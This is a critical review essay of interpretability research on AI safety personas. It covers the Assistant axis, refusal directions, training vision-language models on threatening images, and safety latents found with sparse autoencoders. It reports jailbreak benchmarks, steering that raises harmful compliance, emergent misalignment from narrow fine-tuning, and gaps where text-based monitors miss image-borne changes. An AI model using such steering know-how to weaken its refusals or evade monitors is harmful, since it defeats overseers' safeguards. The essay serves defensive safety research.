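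A cautious character could be calm and meticulous, but a competent forger could have the same traits. Among the traits least similar to the Assistant, impulsiveness might make a model less safe, but being poetic or goofy would not. No trait is among the five most similar to the Assistant in all three models, and only "generous" is in two. Roles line up on PC1 in much the same way across the models, but the Assistant's personality differs somewhat between them.

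Distance from the Assistant is also a weak predictor of whether a character is harmful. Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role in one turn, then asked it a harmful question in the next. The lower the model's position on the axis in the first turn, the more often its second answer was harmful, but the correlations were only 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. As in the invented example, angel and demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon prompts led to more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

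The Assistant end of the axis was more reliable, since positions near it very rarely led to harmful answers. A monitor could therefore use a high value as a sign that a harmful answer is unlikely, at least for requests like these. A low value would be much harder to interpret, because a poem could produce one as easily as a jailbreak.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found very little overlap between the Assistant direction and the refusal direction at layer 20 of two smaller models. The cosine similarity was −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B, so refusal points very slightly away from the Assistant. This overlap is slightly larger than chance, since similarities with a random direction reached 0.042 in absolute value. If the Assistant persona were mainly a cautious one, we might expect the two directions to resemble each other.

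This shows that the Assistant Axis is distinct from a refusal direction. The two may still be related, because later layers can combine information from directions at right angles. Refusal is also only one part of a safety persona. The eco-extremist jailbreak shows that the Assistant can avoid harm by changing its answer instead of declining, which a refusal direction wouldn't detect.

Experiments with personality traits also show that a trait can resemble the Assistant without making a model safer. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that on Llama-3.1-8B, conscientiousness points away from refusal more than any other trait tested, although it is one of the traits closest to Gemma's Assistant. Neuroticism was the only trait that pointed towards refusal. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour, with steering towards "nervous" lowering the attack success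 rate from 25.3% to 21.1%. This made the model only slightly safer, but nervousness is almost the opposite of the calm that characterises Gemma's and Qwen's Assistants.

Models also refuse when prompted to play characters quite unlike the Assistant. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model prompted to play an evil persona complied with 0% of the most harmful requests before steering. Steering raised compliance to 95%, compared with 45% for the Assistant at the same strength. The refusals before steering don't establish that refusal is independent of the Assistant persona, because the prompt may never have displaced the Assistant. In one transcript, the unsteered model refused to play the evil role at all. This reading would also fit the Assistant core that Danilov and colleagues found in their roleplay personas.

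A better test would vary caution and resemblance to the Assistant independently. Researchers could have a model play cautious characters who are not much like the Assistant, such as a stern lifeguard or a nervous night watchman, and a cheerful Assistant that ignores risks. If the model's position on the axis predicted harmful answers across all these characters, the Assistant persona would be a good safety persona. If the characters' caution predicted them instead, the axis would be a useful proxy only in ordinary conversations, where the default character is both helpful and careful.

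Li, Yang and colleagues found that steering with personality traits made Llama-3.1-8B much less safe, including traits that seemed harmless in a prompt. The effects were far weaker in Gemma-3-27B and two Qwen3.5 models. So even if all three families share an Assistant persona, strengthening one of its traits could weaken safety in one family and hardly affect it in another.

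## Training vision-language models on threatening images

Little about the Assistant persona is specifically cautious, but Yang and colleagues claim to have strengthened a persona that is cautious. They trained six vision-language models, with 4 to 11 billion parameters, to describe threatening pictures, and all six then complied with fewer harmful requests. In one of the models they also found an SAE latent they call the "safety-oriented persona latent", and they conclude that features like it appear to exist across model families. The study dates from March 2026 and appeared in July at ACL, a large computational linguistics conference.

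### Why pictures of threats might make a model careful

In Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment (VSFA), Yang and colleagues show a VLM threatening images without labeling them as harmful or contrasting them with safe ones. Developers who want a VLM to handle images safely usually rely on such labels or contrasts, because a picture can easily show a weapon or a break-in but not helpfulness or caution. Yang and colleagues expect the model to learn the vigilance associated with threatening scenes and apply it to other requests.

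The term "self-fulfilling" comes from discussions of emergent misalignment. Alex Turner warned in a 2025 essay that data about misaligned AI might be making AI models misaligned. This idea seems to predict the opposite of what Yang and colleagues expect. If a model becomes more like its training data, pictures of threats should make it more threatening. Vetter and colleagues' text experiments are consistent with this, since answers based on villain stories made both Gemma models somewhat misaligned. The hypothesis therefore needs a reason why the model would take on the character of a wary observer rather than the threat.

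Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment gives no reason to expect VSFA training to strengthen a vigilant persona. In their account, fine-tuning strengthens a character if that character makes the training answers more probable, as a villain does with bad advice about cars. The VSFA answers are neutral descriptions of threatening scenes. A calm observer who doesn't mention the danger would be more likely to write them than a vigilant one, who would point it out.

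Wang and colleagues' test could settle whether a vigilant persona helps the model fit the VSFA data. A researcher would steer the original model with the supposed safety latent and check whether its loss on the VSFA answers falls. If the loss rose instead, the safer behaviour would need another explanation.

### From research abstracts to 4,200 answers

Yang and colleagues built the training data in five steps:

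1. They searched an online archive of research papers with ten terms, such as "AI control problem", and took up to five abstracts per term.
2. GPT-4o-mini turned the abstracts into prompts for an image generator, in 12 visual styles and 15 settings, such as a laboratory or a home.
3. The generator produced 700 pictures.
4. GPT-4o-mini answered six questions about each picture, which gave 4,200 question-answer pairs. The 16 question templates include "What elements are present in the image?"
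5. GPT-4o-mini also scored the pairs for neutrality, clarity and consistency, and the researchers discarded those with an overall score below 6 out of 10.

They then fine-tuned the language model inside each VLM on these pairs and left the image encoder frozen.

Neutrality matters most, because a word such as "dangerous" would directly signal to the model how to regard a picture. The researchers would accept a question about what equipment is visible in a laboratory, but not one about which dangerous chemicals are there. The filter may not strictly enforce neutrality. In the one example they print, the overall score of 8.2 is the plain average of 8.5, 7.2 and 9.0. A pair that scored 2 for neutrality and 9 for both other criteria would average 6.7 and could stay in the dataset unless GPT-4o-mini recommended discarding it.

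Some safety language may also be hard to avoid. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's image prompts concentrate on features such as dark lighting, red warning signs and surveillance cameras. It would be difficult to list what is in such a picture without using the word "warning".

GPT-4o-mini also wrote its answers from the image prompt, without seeing the image. The vision-language model therefore learns from text about a threatening scene as well as from an image of one. Training a model on the same answers with blank images could show whether the original images contribute anything.

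### Attack success before and after training

The main results cover four models and three safety benchmarks. According to *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), FigStep turns harmful instructions into images of text, which the model has to read. MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with related pictures. In SPA-VL, the harm often comes from the combination of picture and question. GPT-4o judged all the answers. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three benchmarks and the share of harmless questions that each model refused after training.

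| Model | Family of the language model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless questions refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen | 38.77% | 14.18% | 2.62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen | 42.12% | 15.88% | 3.45% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Mistral | 48.52% | 18.68% | 2.35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Llama | 68.71% | 23.76% | 1.82% |

These large reductions varied across benchmarks but hardly at all across models. In every model, the attack success rate fell by about 80% of its original value on FigStep, 60% on MM-SafetyBench and 50% on SPA-VL.

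Yang and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on only 60 pictures each and tested them on FigStep alone. The rate fell from 37.0% to 7.2% in Gemma, again a reduction of about 80%, and from 49.8% to 17.6% in Llama, a reduction of about 65%.

The models do not seem to have achieved this by refusing everything. The harmless questions come from MM-Vet, a test of general abilities such as recognition, reading and arithmetic. Two other defences led to far more refusals on this test. VLGuard, which fine-tunes a model on labelled harmful and harmless examples, led to refusal rates of 9% to 13%. AdaShield, which adds a prompt telling the model to inspect the image for harmful content and to answer "I am sorry" if it finds any, led to rates of 25% to 31%. VSFA also lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores by less than half a percentage point on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

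However, the comparison leaves out the refusal rates of the models without VSFA, so it doesn't show whether VSFA raised them. Most MM-Vet questions also have nothing to do with danger. A harder test of whether the models had become cautious or just refused too readily would use harmless questions that look risky, such as a photo of a cleaning cupboard with a question about how to store bleach.

Average attack success rates after VSFA are within 0.6 percentage points of those after VLGuard in all four models. VSFA does better on SPA-VL, and VLGuard does better on the other two benchmarks. The methods differ much more in the quality of the answers. On a "constructive score" from 0 to 1, covering politeness, willingness to help, task completion, coherence and information, VSFA averaged between 0.44 and 0.52 and VLGuard between 0.25 and 0.33.

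The training could have lowered attack success without making the models more careful. A model that has practised describing pictures might describe a FigStep picture instead of carrying out the instruction printed in it, and the judge would count this as a failed attack. This is consistent with attack success falling most on FigStep, where the whole request is in the picture.

It fits SPA-VL less well, since the rate also fell by half there. The constructive scores don't settle the question, because a polite and informative description would score well on several of the five criteria. Yang and colleagues give an example of a trained model explaining the risk and offering safer alternatives, but they introduce it as something the model "might say". A sample of real answers, sorted into refusals, warnings and plain descriptions, would show how much of the effect comes from each.

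### The missing comparison with ordinary pictures

Attributing the effect to threatening content requires comparing threatening pictures with ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues varied the style of the pictures, the model that wrote the data and the type of training data, but they don't report a run that used the same questions with ordinary pictures.

The style experiment used twelve copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each trained on 50 pictures in a single style. The success rate of FigStep attacks fell from 35.6% to between 11.2% and 13.7%, whatever the style. The paper concludes that the effect comes from what the pictures show, not how they look. But all twelve sets showed threats, so the experiment doesn't show whether content matters. If training on 50 pictures of kitchens and parks also lowered the rate to about 12%, the threats would be irrelevant to the effect.

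Training on threatening pictures worked better than training on text-only safety data or on a mixture of the two, beating the mixture by 4 to 7 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to text training changing only the language model and leaving the visual pathway as it was, but they froze the image encoder during VSFA as well. The text data also differed in content, since it apparently included explicit refusals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of images from the effect of what the answers contained.

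They also compared four models as authors of the data, using 60 pictures each and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the student.

| Author of prompts and answers | Average answer length (characters) | FigStep attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 659 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 | 769 | 22.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1,322 | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,467 | 28.8% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the pictures. After reading the prompts, they judged that GPT-4o-mini's were short and concrete and produced a consistent atmosphere of threat, whereas GPT-5's were abstract and Gemini's were too detailed. If they are right, this is the best evidence that the threat matters, because weaker threats had weaker effects. But they made this judgement when they already knew the results. Independent ratings of how threatening each set of pictures looks would make their explanation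 much more convincing.

Answer length could also explain these results, since the shortest answers worked best and the longest worst. Yang and colleagues reject this because GPT-5's answers are only slightly longer than GPT-4o-mini's, yet nearly twice as many attacks succeeded after training on them. But they also suggest that GPT-4o-mini's concise answers help the student give short refusals, which would make length part of the explanation. Rao and colleagues found that misalignment and realignment in language models are both highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data, so cutting all four sets of answers to the same length would be a sensible precaution. Yang and colleagues also chose GPT-4o-mini using FigStep scores, which probably makes the FigStep figures in the main results a little too favourable.

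Other research suggests that ordinary pictures could change refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) measured refusals in ten VLMs. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful text requests without an image, and adding any image, even a blank one, raised this to between 88% and 99%. Harmful images had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in which Yang and colleagues looked for a safety persona, lowering its refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) also argues that irrelevant properties of an image affect whether a VLM refuses.

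However, these studies concern images shown at test time, and training may work differently. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) argues that visual instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to answer questions about pictures, makes the model easier to jailbreak. If short training on ordinary pictures did the same, a control run using such pictures would leave attack success unchanged or even raise it, which would strongly support Yang and colleagues.

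The first of these studies also bears on the premise of VSFA. Nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time when a harmful image came with a harmless question. Refusal depended mainly on the text. A picture of a threat may still activate some internal vigilance without causing a refusal, but this can't be assumed.

### Eight latents that steer both ways

Yang and colleagues looked for the persona with an SAE trained on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model. They ran the original and the VSFA-trained model on MM-SafetyBench prompts, averaged each latent's activation over the answer tokens, and kept the 1,000 latents whose averages rose most from the original model to the trained one. They then steered the models with these latents. For eight of them, adding the latent to the original model lowered attack success and subtracting it from the trained model raised attack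 success.

| Latent | Label | Examples of closest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| #12 | Safety-oriented persona | warning, caution, harmful, refuse |
| #47 | Risk awareness | danger, risk, careful, avoid |
| #89 | Refusal pattern | sorry, cannot, unable, regret |
| #156 | Ethical reasoning | ethical, moral, wrong, responsible |
| #284 | Harm recognition | harmful, dangerous, illegal, unsafe |
| #312 | Alternative suggestion | instead, alternative, suggest, recommend |
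| #458 | Explanation pattern | because, therefore, reason, explain |
| #521 | Context discrimination | context, situation, intent, purpose |

Latent #12 had the largest effect in both directions. Adding it to the original model lowered attack success by 18 percentage points, and removing it from the trained model raised attack success by 14 points. VSFA lowered attack success by 26 points on MM-SafetyBench. If the steering tests used the same benchmark, adding this one latent could reproduce about two thirds of the effect of training, and removing it would undo about half.

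That is a strong result for a single latent, but the paper leaves out details that would affect how far to trust it. The appendix on the SAE doesn't give the dictionary size, the number of active latents, the training data, the layer number or the reconstruction quality. The main text cites a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B as its method, while the appendix describes an SAE for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It is also unclear whether the training data included images, which matters because the SAE is meant to explain how a model responds to them.

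The ranking could reflect changes in what the models wrote rather than in how their latents respond to text, because each model was writing its own answers. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on refusals and 0 on all other answers, in both models. On MM-SafetyBench, 42.26% of attacks succeeded before training and 16.31% after. If every failed attack ended in a refusal, the latent's mean activation would rise from about 0.58 to 0.84, even though its response to any given text had not changed. Several of the eight latents look like this kind, since "sorry", "instead" and "because" are typical words in a polite refusal. Running both models on the same written answers would remove this problem.

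The steering test is harder to pass by chance than the ranking, but the threshold for passing is unclear. A latent with no real effect would move attack success in the required direction about half the time in each test, so about 250 of 1,000 such latents would pass both by chance. Since only eight passed, Yang and colleagues presumably required a minimum effect, but they don't give one. They also don't mention using separate prompts to choose latents and to measure their effects. If they used the same prompts for both, the effect of the best of 1,000 latents would look larger than it is, though this alone is unlikely to produce an 18-point effect.

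The comparison also includes no random latents and, more importantly for a Qwen model, no structured but unrelated ones.

Strong steering can also make a model's answers incoherent, and incoherent answers rarely help an attacker. *REINS* (2026) reports that some earlier SAE steering methods achieved "only apparent safety through collapse". Wang and colleagues set a limit on incoherent answers, but the VSFA appendix describes no such limit, so the 18-point fall could partly reflect damaged text. Damaged text cannot explain the 14-point rise after removing the latent, because an attack succeeds only if the model writes a usable answer. That rise is therefore better evidence that the latent affects safety.

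Even then, nobody has shown that latent #12 makes the model refuse harmful requests without also making it refuse harmless ones. Yang and colleagues measured refusals of harmless questions in the trained models, but not in the original model with latent #12 added. If the steered model also refused harmless requests, such as describing a picture of a birthday cake, the latent would be closer to a general tendency to refuse than to a cautious persona.

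### A cautious character or a harm detector

The case for a persona rests mainly on what latent #12 represents. Yang and colleagues looked at the tokens closest to its decoder direction and the chatbot conversations that activate it most, and had GPT-4o write an explanation. The resulting label, "vigilance and caution patterns for identifying harmful requests", would also fit a harm detector.

Words such as "warning", "harmful" and "refuse" would fit either a harm detector that leads to refusals or a latent for the text on safety labels. The token lists for latent #12 and latent #284, which Yang and colleagues call harm recognition, both include "harmful" and "unsafe". If the researchers had swapped the names of these two latents, a reader would have little reason to object based on the token lists.

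The two-way steering test doesn't show that the latent represents a character either, since a harm detector or a plain refusal direction could pass both parts of it. The test does support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the latent controls refusals rather than merely correlating with them.

The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o has much better support because Wang and colleagues tested it on persona jailbreaks and unrelated open-ended questions. Nobody has reported comparable tests for latent #12.

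One simple test would be to show the steered model a photo of a ladder on a wet floor and ask what colour the ladder is. A vigilant character would probably mention the floor, whereas a detector for harmful requests would have nothing to detect, because the request is harmless. A researcher could also ask the model for advice on planning a mountain hike, lending money to a stranger and choosing between two job offers. More careful answers to all three would suggest a character, while ordinary answers would suggest that the latent matters only when a request looks harmful. In that case, appending Zhao and colleagues' question about harm could show whether the latent is a harm detector or a refusal direction.

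### From one model to four families

Yang and colleagues combine their own results with those of Arditi and Chen to argue that the persona is shared across model families. They ran an SAE analysis on only one of their six models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They write that latent #12 "works bidirectionally on two different models", but these are Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after VSFA, so the same direction should have much the same effect in both.

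For the other five models, the evidence is behavioural. Attack success fell consistently, which is good evidence that the method works in all of them but little evidence that they share a persona. AdaShield's prompt also reduced average attack success in all four main models, by between 60% and 63% of the original value. The prompt's instruction to look for harmful content and apologise is enough to explain that reduction, without assuming that it activated the same persona in each model.

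The models are also less independent than they might seem from Yang and colleagues' statement that all six use different image encoders and language models. The table shows where each model's components come from.

| Model | Language model | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | Based on SigLIP 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2 | CLIP |
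| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Mistral | CLIP |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 | SigLIP |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Llama 3.1 | Meta's own |

The two LLaVA models start from the same CLIP encoder, and SigLIP 2 is a successor to the encoder in Gemma 3. The six models use language models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma). That is still a reasonable spread, and VSFA changes only the language model, so the shared encoders are not a serious problem for the behavioural result.

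Yang and colleagues connect the behaviour to persona features in other families by citing Arditi and Chen, who found misaligned persona features in Llama and Qwen. They note that most of these features recurred across three fine-tuning runs and conclude that persona features are "a general property of instruction-tuned language models". But those runs show only that the features are stable within each model. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters are also a narrow basis for a claim about all instruction-tuned models.

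Yang and colleagues' last step is to argue by symmetry that if toxic persona features exist across model families, safety-oriented ones should too. This doesn't follow, because a model could behave safely just by having no active villain persona. For example, if a model complies with harmful requests whenever its villain latent rises above 1, training that keeps the latent at 0 would make the model safe without any latent for caution. Subtracting the villain direction would also lower attack success, so the steering results could look much like those for a safety persona.

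Villains and cautious people may also appear differently in pretraining text. Fiction is full of villains, and their speech is easy to recognise. Caution is spread across manuals, medical advice and conversations between parents and children, so a model might represent it as several separate habits. In GPT-4o, the latents that became less active during harmful training mostly represented a sensible adviser rather than a watchful guardian.

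The suppressed latents that Vetter and colleagues found are more direct evidence for a safety persona than the symmetry argument is. But the latents that realigned the models had quite different descriptions across model families, so if each family has a safety persona, those personas may not be the same.

Yang and colleagues could strengthen their claim with mostly existing tools, because Danilov and colleagues have already used SAEs to study Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models. Repeating the search in Gemma would show whether VSFA also strengthens a latent there that steers refusals in both directions. A positive result would give matching causal evidence from two model families, but would not show whether the two latents represent the same thing.

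### Other work on personas and misalignment in vision-language models

No independent replication of VSFA seems to have appeared yet. The closest related experiment did the opposite. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used pictures to make Gemma 3 4B misaligned. They trained it on 1,500 examples that pair photos of faces with racist answers about the people shown. One question is whether a young woman would make a good AI assistant because she looks obedient. They then asked the model about everyday photos unrelated to race.

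A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question. The figures below are averages of these scores, so they aren't comparable with the misalignment rates in earlier studies. On questions about photos, the original model scored 1.37 and the fine-tuned model scored 70.71. On text-only questions, the fine-tuned model scored 41.19. With a smaller LoRA adapter, which limits how much training can change the model, the fine-tuned model scored 39.12 with photos and 1.19 without, a wider gap.

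Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests may greatly underestimate a VLM's misalignment. The warning seems justified for this model, but the images may not be the reason. The text-only questions differed from those asked with images, and every training example had included a photo. Li and colleagues found that misalignment weakens as a prompt becomes less similar to the training data, which could account for much of the gap between the text and image results. Unlike in VSFA, the adapters covered both the image encoder and the language model.

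The experiment is also not an exact reversal of VSFA, because Gulati and Raval paired ordinary photos with harmful answers, whereas Yang and colleagues paired threatening pictures with harmless answers. The Gemma result shows that the answers in a narrow set of picture questions can change a VLM's general behaviour. It does not establish whether pictures can do so when the answers are neutral.

One of their attempts to repair the misaligned model comes close to the control that VSFA lacks. They fine-tuned it on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated domain, and its score fell from 70.71 to 40.79. So harmless picture questions can make a VLM considerably safer without threatening images designed to teach vigilance. But this model had just been misaligned, and a normal model might have less to gain.

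Steering worked less well. Gulati and Raval subtracted the average difference between the fine-tuned and the original model's activations, and the best setting lowered the score to 50.36. Steering a different layer at the same strength left it at 69.09, probably because it damaged the answers. They also report that ten directions capture 60% to 70% of the variation in the misaligned model's activations, which they take as a sign that misalignment occupies a small part of the space. But they did this calculation only for the fine-tuned model, and the original model's activations may be just as concentrated. They didn't look for persona features, so the study doesn't show whether a toxic character like GPT-4o's causes the behaviour.

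Research on milder personalities gives mixed results. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) tested multimodal models with personality questionnaires, image captions and questions about pictures, and found that existing prompt-based methods of giving them personality traits had limited effect. *Personality Vector* (2025) instead changed the weights, merging personality traits learned from text dialogues into VLMs. When asked how a scene made them feel, the models interpreted the same image differently depending on the trait, and ten human annotators compared how favourable the models' impressions were. So a personality learned from text can affect how a model responds to a picture, at least when the question invites an emotional answer.

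## Whether a language model's features survive the addition of vision

A VLM starts with whatever persona features its language model had, but those features may not respond to pictures. Ordinary training only requires the projector to make correct answers more probable, so it doesn't have to place a photo of a knife near the word "knife". Nobody seems to have tested whether a persona feature responds to pictures, so the closest evidence comes from features for objects and from refusal directions.

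### A text SAE applied to LLaVA

In a study they describe as work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested whether an SAE trained on text also works on images. They took an existing SAE for Gemma 2B, with 16,384 latents, and applied it unchanged to LLaVA-Gemma-2B, a VLM built on that model. The images were small photos from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and the VLM converted each one into 576 tokens. Using 100 photos per category, the researchers dropped latents that appeared more than 1,000 times overall, counted which of the rest were active most often, and read the descriptions those latents had from text.

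| Layer | Most frequent latent for dolphins | Photos | Most frequent latent for clouds | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment | 30 | Possessive pronouns | 4 |
| 6 | A book title, *The Blue Zones* | 25 | Weather conditions | 24 |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research | 88 | Aerial activities | 62 |
| 12 | Ocean animals and their habitats | 77 | Divine creation and celestial glory | 92 |

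The descriptions start to fit the pictures about halfway through the network, but not always. At layer 12, a latent for cloud computing was active on 89 of the 100 cloud photos. These photos seem to have activated something linked to the word "cloud" as well as to clouds themselves. Similarly, a photo of a warning sign might activate a safety latent, such as one for warnings, without making the model any more careful.

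Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict each photo's category from the latents' activations. Layer 10 worked better than layers 6 and 17. They report a score of 0.83 from LLaVA, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the image encoder alone. A simpler probe using only the end-of-image token scored 0.48.

The high score shows that the latents preserve the differences between categories, but not that their descriptions still apply. For example, a classifier can recognise images of clouds from a latent described as "cloud computing". An SAE with random weights might also preserve many of these differences, so it would be a useful baseline. The descriptions by layer are better evidence that the latents keep their meaning, although they cover only a few of the 100 categories.

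### Training the projector to fit the SAE

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, train the projector to produce image tokens that a text SAE can reconstruct. Their method, VISTA, adds one term to the usual training loss:

L = L_answer + L_SAE

L_SAE = (1/|M|) Σ ‖SAE_l(e_l) − e_l‖², summed over the layers l in M

L_answer measures how badly the model predicts the correct text. The vector e_l is an image token's residual stream at layer l, SAE_l(e_l) is its reconstruction by that layer's text SAE, and M is the set of layers included, in practice the first five. An SAE trained on text reconstructs vectors well if they resemble its training data, so image tokens that differ from that data produce a large error. The image encoder, language model and SAEs stay frozen, so training can reduce this error only by changing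 the projector.

To measure the effect, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active latents at each layer for each image and looked up their existing text descriptions. A judge model counted a match if at least one of the three described something visible in the image. With Gemma 2 2B and the DINOv2 image encoder, VISTA roughly tripled the average matching rate compared with the ordinary projector. The paper reports a rate of 0.63 with VISTA on ordinary photos and 0.58 on sketches, paintings and similar images. If the 0.63 is an average over the same layers, the ordinary projector's rate was only about one in five.

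Results with ordinary projectors also differed between the two model families. In Gemma, the text SAE reconstructed image tokens poorly in early layers and well only near the end of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, reconstruction was poor and the matching rate was low at every layer.

Llama could still use the pictures. With DINOv2 and an ordinary projector, Llama answered 41.0% of questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, and Gemma 2 2B answered 43.5%. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present, both scored 76.6%. Llama evidently received useful information in a form that the text SAE couldn't represent. Llama may therefore have recognised a danger even if a safety latent stays inactive on its image tokens.

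These results come from frozen language models with linear projectors. In many VLMs, including LLaVA-Gemma, the language model is also fine-tuned on images. This fine-tuning could bring image and text tokens closer together, but it could also alter the text features, so a developer would need to test for each change separately.

Steering tests the alignment causally. In 100 photos, Kravets and colleagues selected the image tokens that cover an object, then subtracted that object's text direction from them or added another object's. A judge gave 0 if the description didn't change as intended, 1 if it did but included invented details, and 2 if it did without invented details. The table gives average scores with DINOv2.

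| Language model | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 1.46 | 0.04 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.02 | 1.56 |

Text directions therefore had almost no useful effect on image tokens from ordinary projectors. However, the researchers steered only the first two or three layers, where ordinary Gemma's image tokens don't yet resemble text. The same directions might work better in Gemma's later layers.

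In one example, the researchers asked the model whether a dog in a photo was safe to approach, and it answered yes. After they added a "danger" direction to the tokens covering the dog, it answered no. This changed the model's judgement of the dog, but it doesn't show that the model became more cautious in general.

The image encoder matters too. With Gemma 2 2B, the token that most strongly activated an object's latent lay on that object 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% of the time with CLIP, the encoder in both of Yang and colleagues' LLaVA models, so a knife latent could activate on a patch of empty wall. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) train SAEs on vision-language encoders rather than on the language model, and they steer LLaVA's answers by changing CLIP's activations. But an SAE for the encoder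 can't show whether the language model's safety features respond to the encoder's output.

### One concept, two directions

A model might also use different directions to represent the same concept in pictures and in text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested this in CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. These models give a picture and its caption similar vectors in a joint embedding space, so that a search for one can find the other. They don't write answers.

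The researchers trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors. They then looked for latents that were active on the same picture-caption pairs, and compared their decoder directions using cosine distance:

distance = 1 − cos(image direction, text direction)

The distance is 0 when two latents point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For CLIP's matched baseball latents, the correlation between activations was 0.67 and the distance was 0.42, or about 55 degrees. For the policeman latents, the distance was 0.50, or 60 degrees. Pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer, but even for pairs with correlations of at least 0.8, the distances didn't cluster around zero in any of the four models. Larger versions of the models gave similar results.

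This affects what an SAE trained on pictures and text together would learn. If two directions for the same concept are 60 degrees apart, a single latent halfway between them misses a quarter of each one's squared length. With enough latents, the SAE can reconstruct both directions more accurately by using one latent for pictures and another for text. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer to train separate SAEs and match their latents afterwards, as one might match dictionaries from different models.

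Some of the measured distance may come from the SAEs, since two SAEs trained separately on the same pictures might also learn different directions. Comparing two such image SAEs would show how much. The results don't directly apply to chat models, where a language model processes image tokens through many further layers. Lee and colleagues leave models such as LLaVA to future work. If a caution feature in a chat model had image and text directions 60 degrees apart, a monitor using the text direction would detect only half of any change along the image direction.

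### Refusal directions and pictures of harm

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested directly whether a refusal direction found with text works when the harm is in a picture. They extracted the direction from harmful and harmless written instructions in Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. InternVL 3.5 8B is itself built on a Qwen language model, so these three models represent two families. The researchers then asked each model to caption safe and unsafe images while steering with

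h′ = h + α(h·d̂)d̂

This pushes an activation further towards refusal if h·d̂ is positive and further towards acceptance if it is negative. At most layers, all three models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries some information about harm in images. But steering at layer 10 of Gemma 3 also made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images.

D'Incà and colleagues traced this problem to a component that images share regardless of their content, and which happens to point towards refusal. As an invented example, suppose harmless text has a value of −2 along the refusal direction and harmful text 2, while a harmless picture has 3.5 and a harmful one 4.5. Steering fails because both pictures have positive values, so the rule pushes both towards refusal. If pictures without meaningful content average 4, subtracting that average gives −0.5 for the harmless picture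 and 0.5 for the harmful one, and the rule can now separate them.

The researchers used randomly coloured images to estimate this average. After they subtracted it, harmful and harmless images separated better along the text direction in all three models. They then built a method that steers only activations that still point towards refusal and chooses the strength and layer automatically. It increased refusals of video jailbreaks in Qwen3-VL by 59.4%, and they used no harmful images or videos to find the direction.

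A shared shift is easier to correct than a difference in direction like the one Lee and colleagues describe, because subtracting an average moves every image's representation by the same amount but can't rotate a concept's direction. The subtraction helped, so the text and image directions for harm in these models probably overlap at least partly.

A fixed text direction may still be a poor way to prevent attacks. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) reports only modest safety gains from steering LLaVA-1.5-7B with a single refusal direction. Attacks succeeded 36.6% of the time when the steering was applied at layer 14 and 25.9% when it was applied at the last layer. A direction that varied with the input worked better.

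*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports a search of ten VLMs for neurons that contribute to refusals, done by replacing each neuron's activation with its average on safe inputs. The search found 48 to 130 such neurons per model with harmful text, but at most nine with harmful pictures, and two models had none for pictures.

They then silenced the neurons they had found with text. When the user typed a harmful request, refusals fell by 43 percentage points on average. When the harm was only in the picture and the question asked for detailed steps to perform the activity shown, refusals fell by 20 points, from about 65% to 46%. So neurons found with text also contribute to refusals of harmful pictures, but about 70% of those refusals remained without those neurons. Silencing the few neurons found with pictures had no consistent effect, and in Qwen3-VL-2B it raised refusals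 by 24 points.

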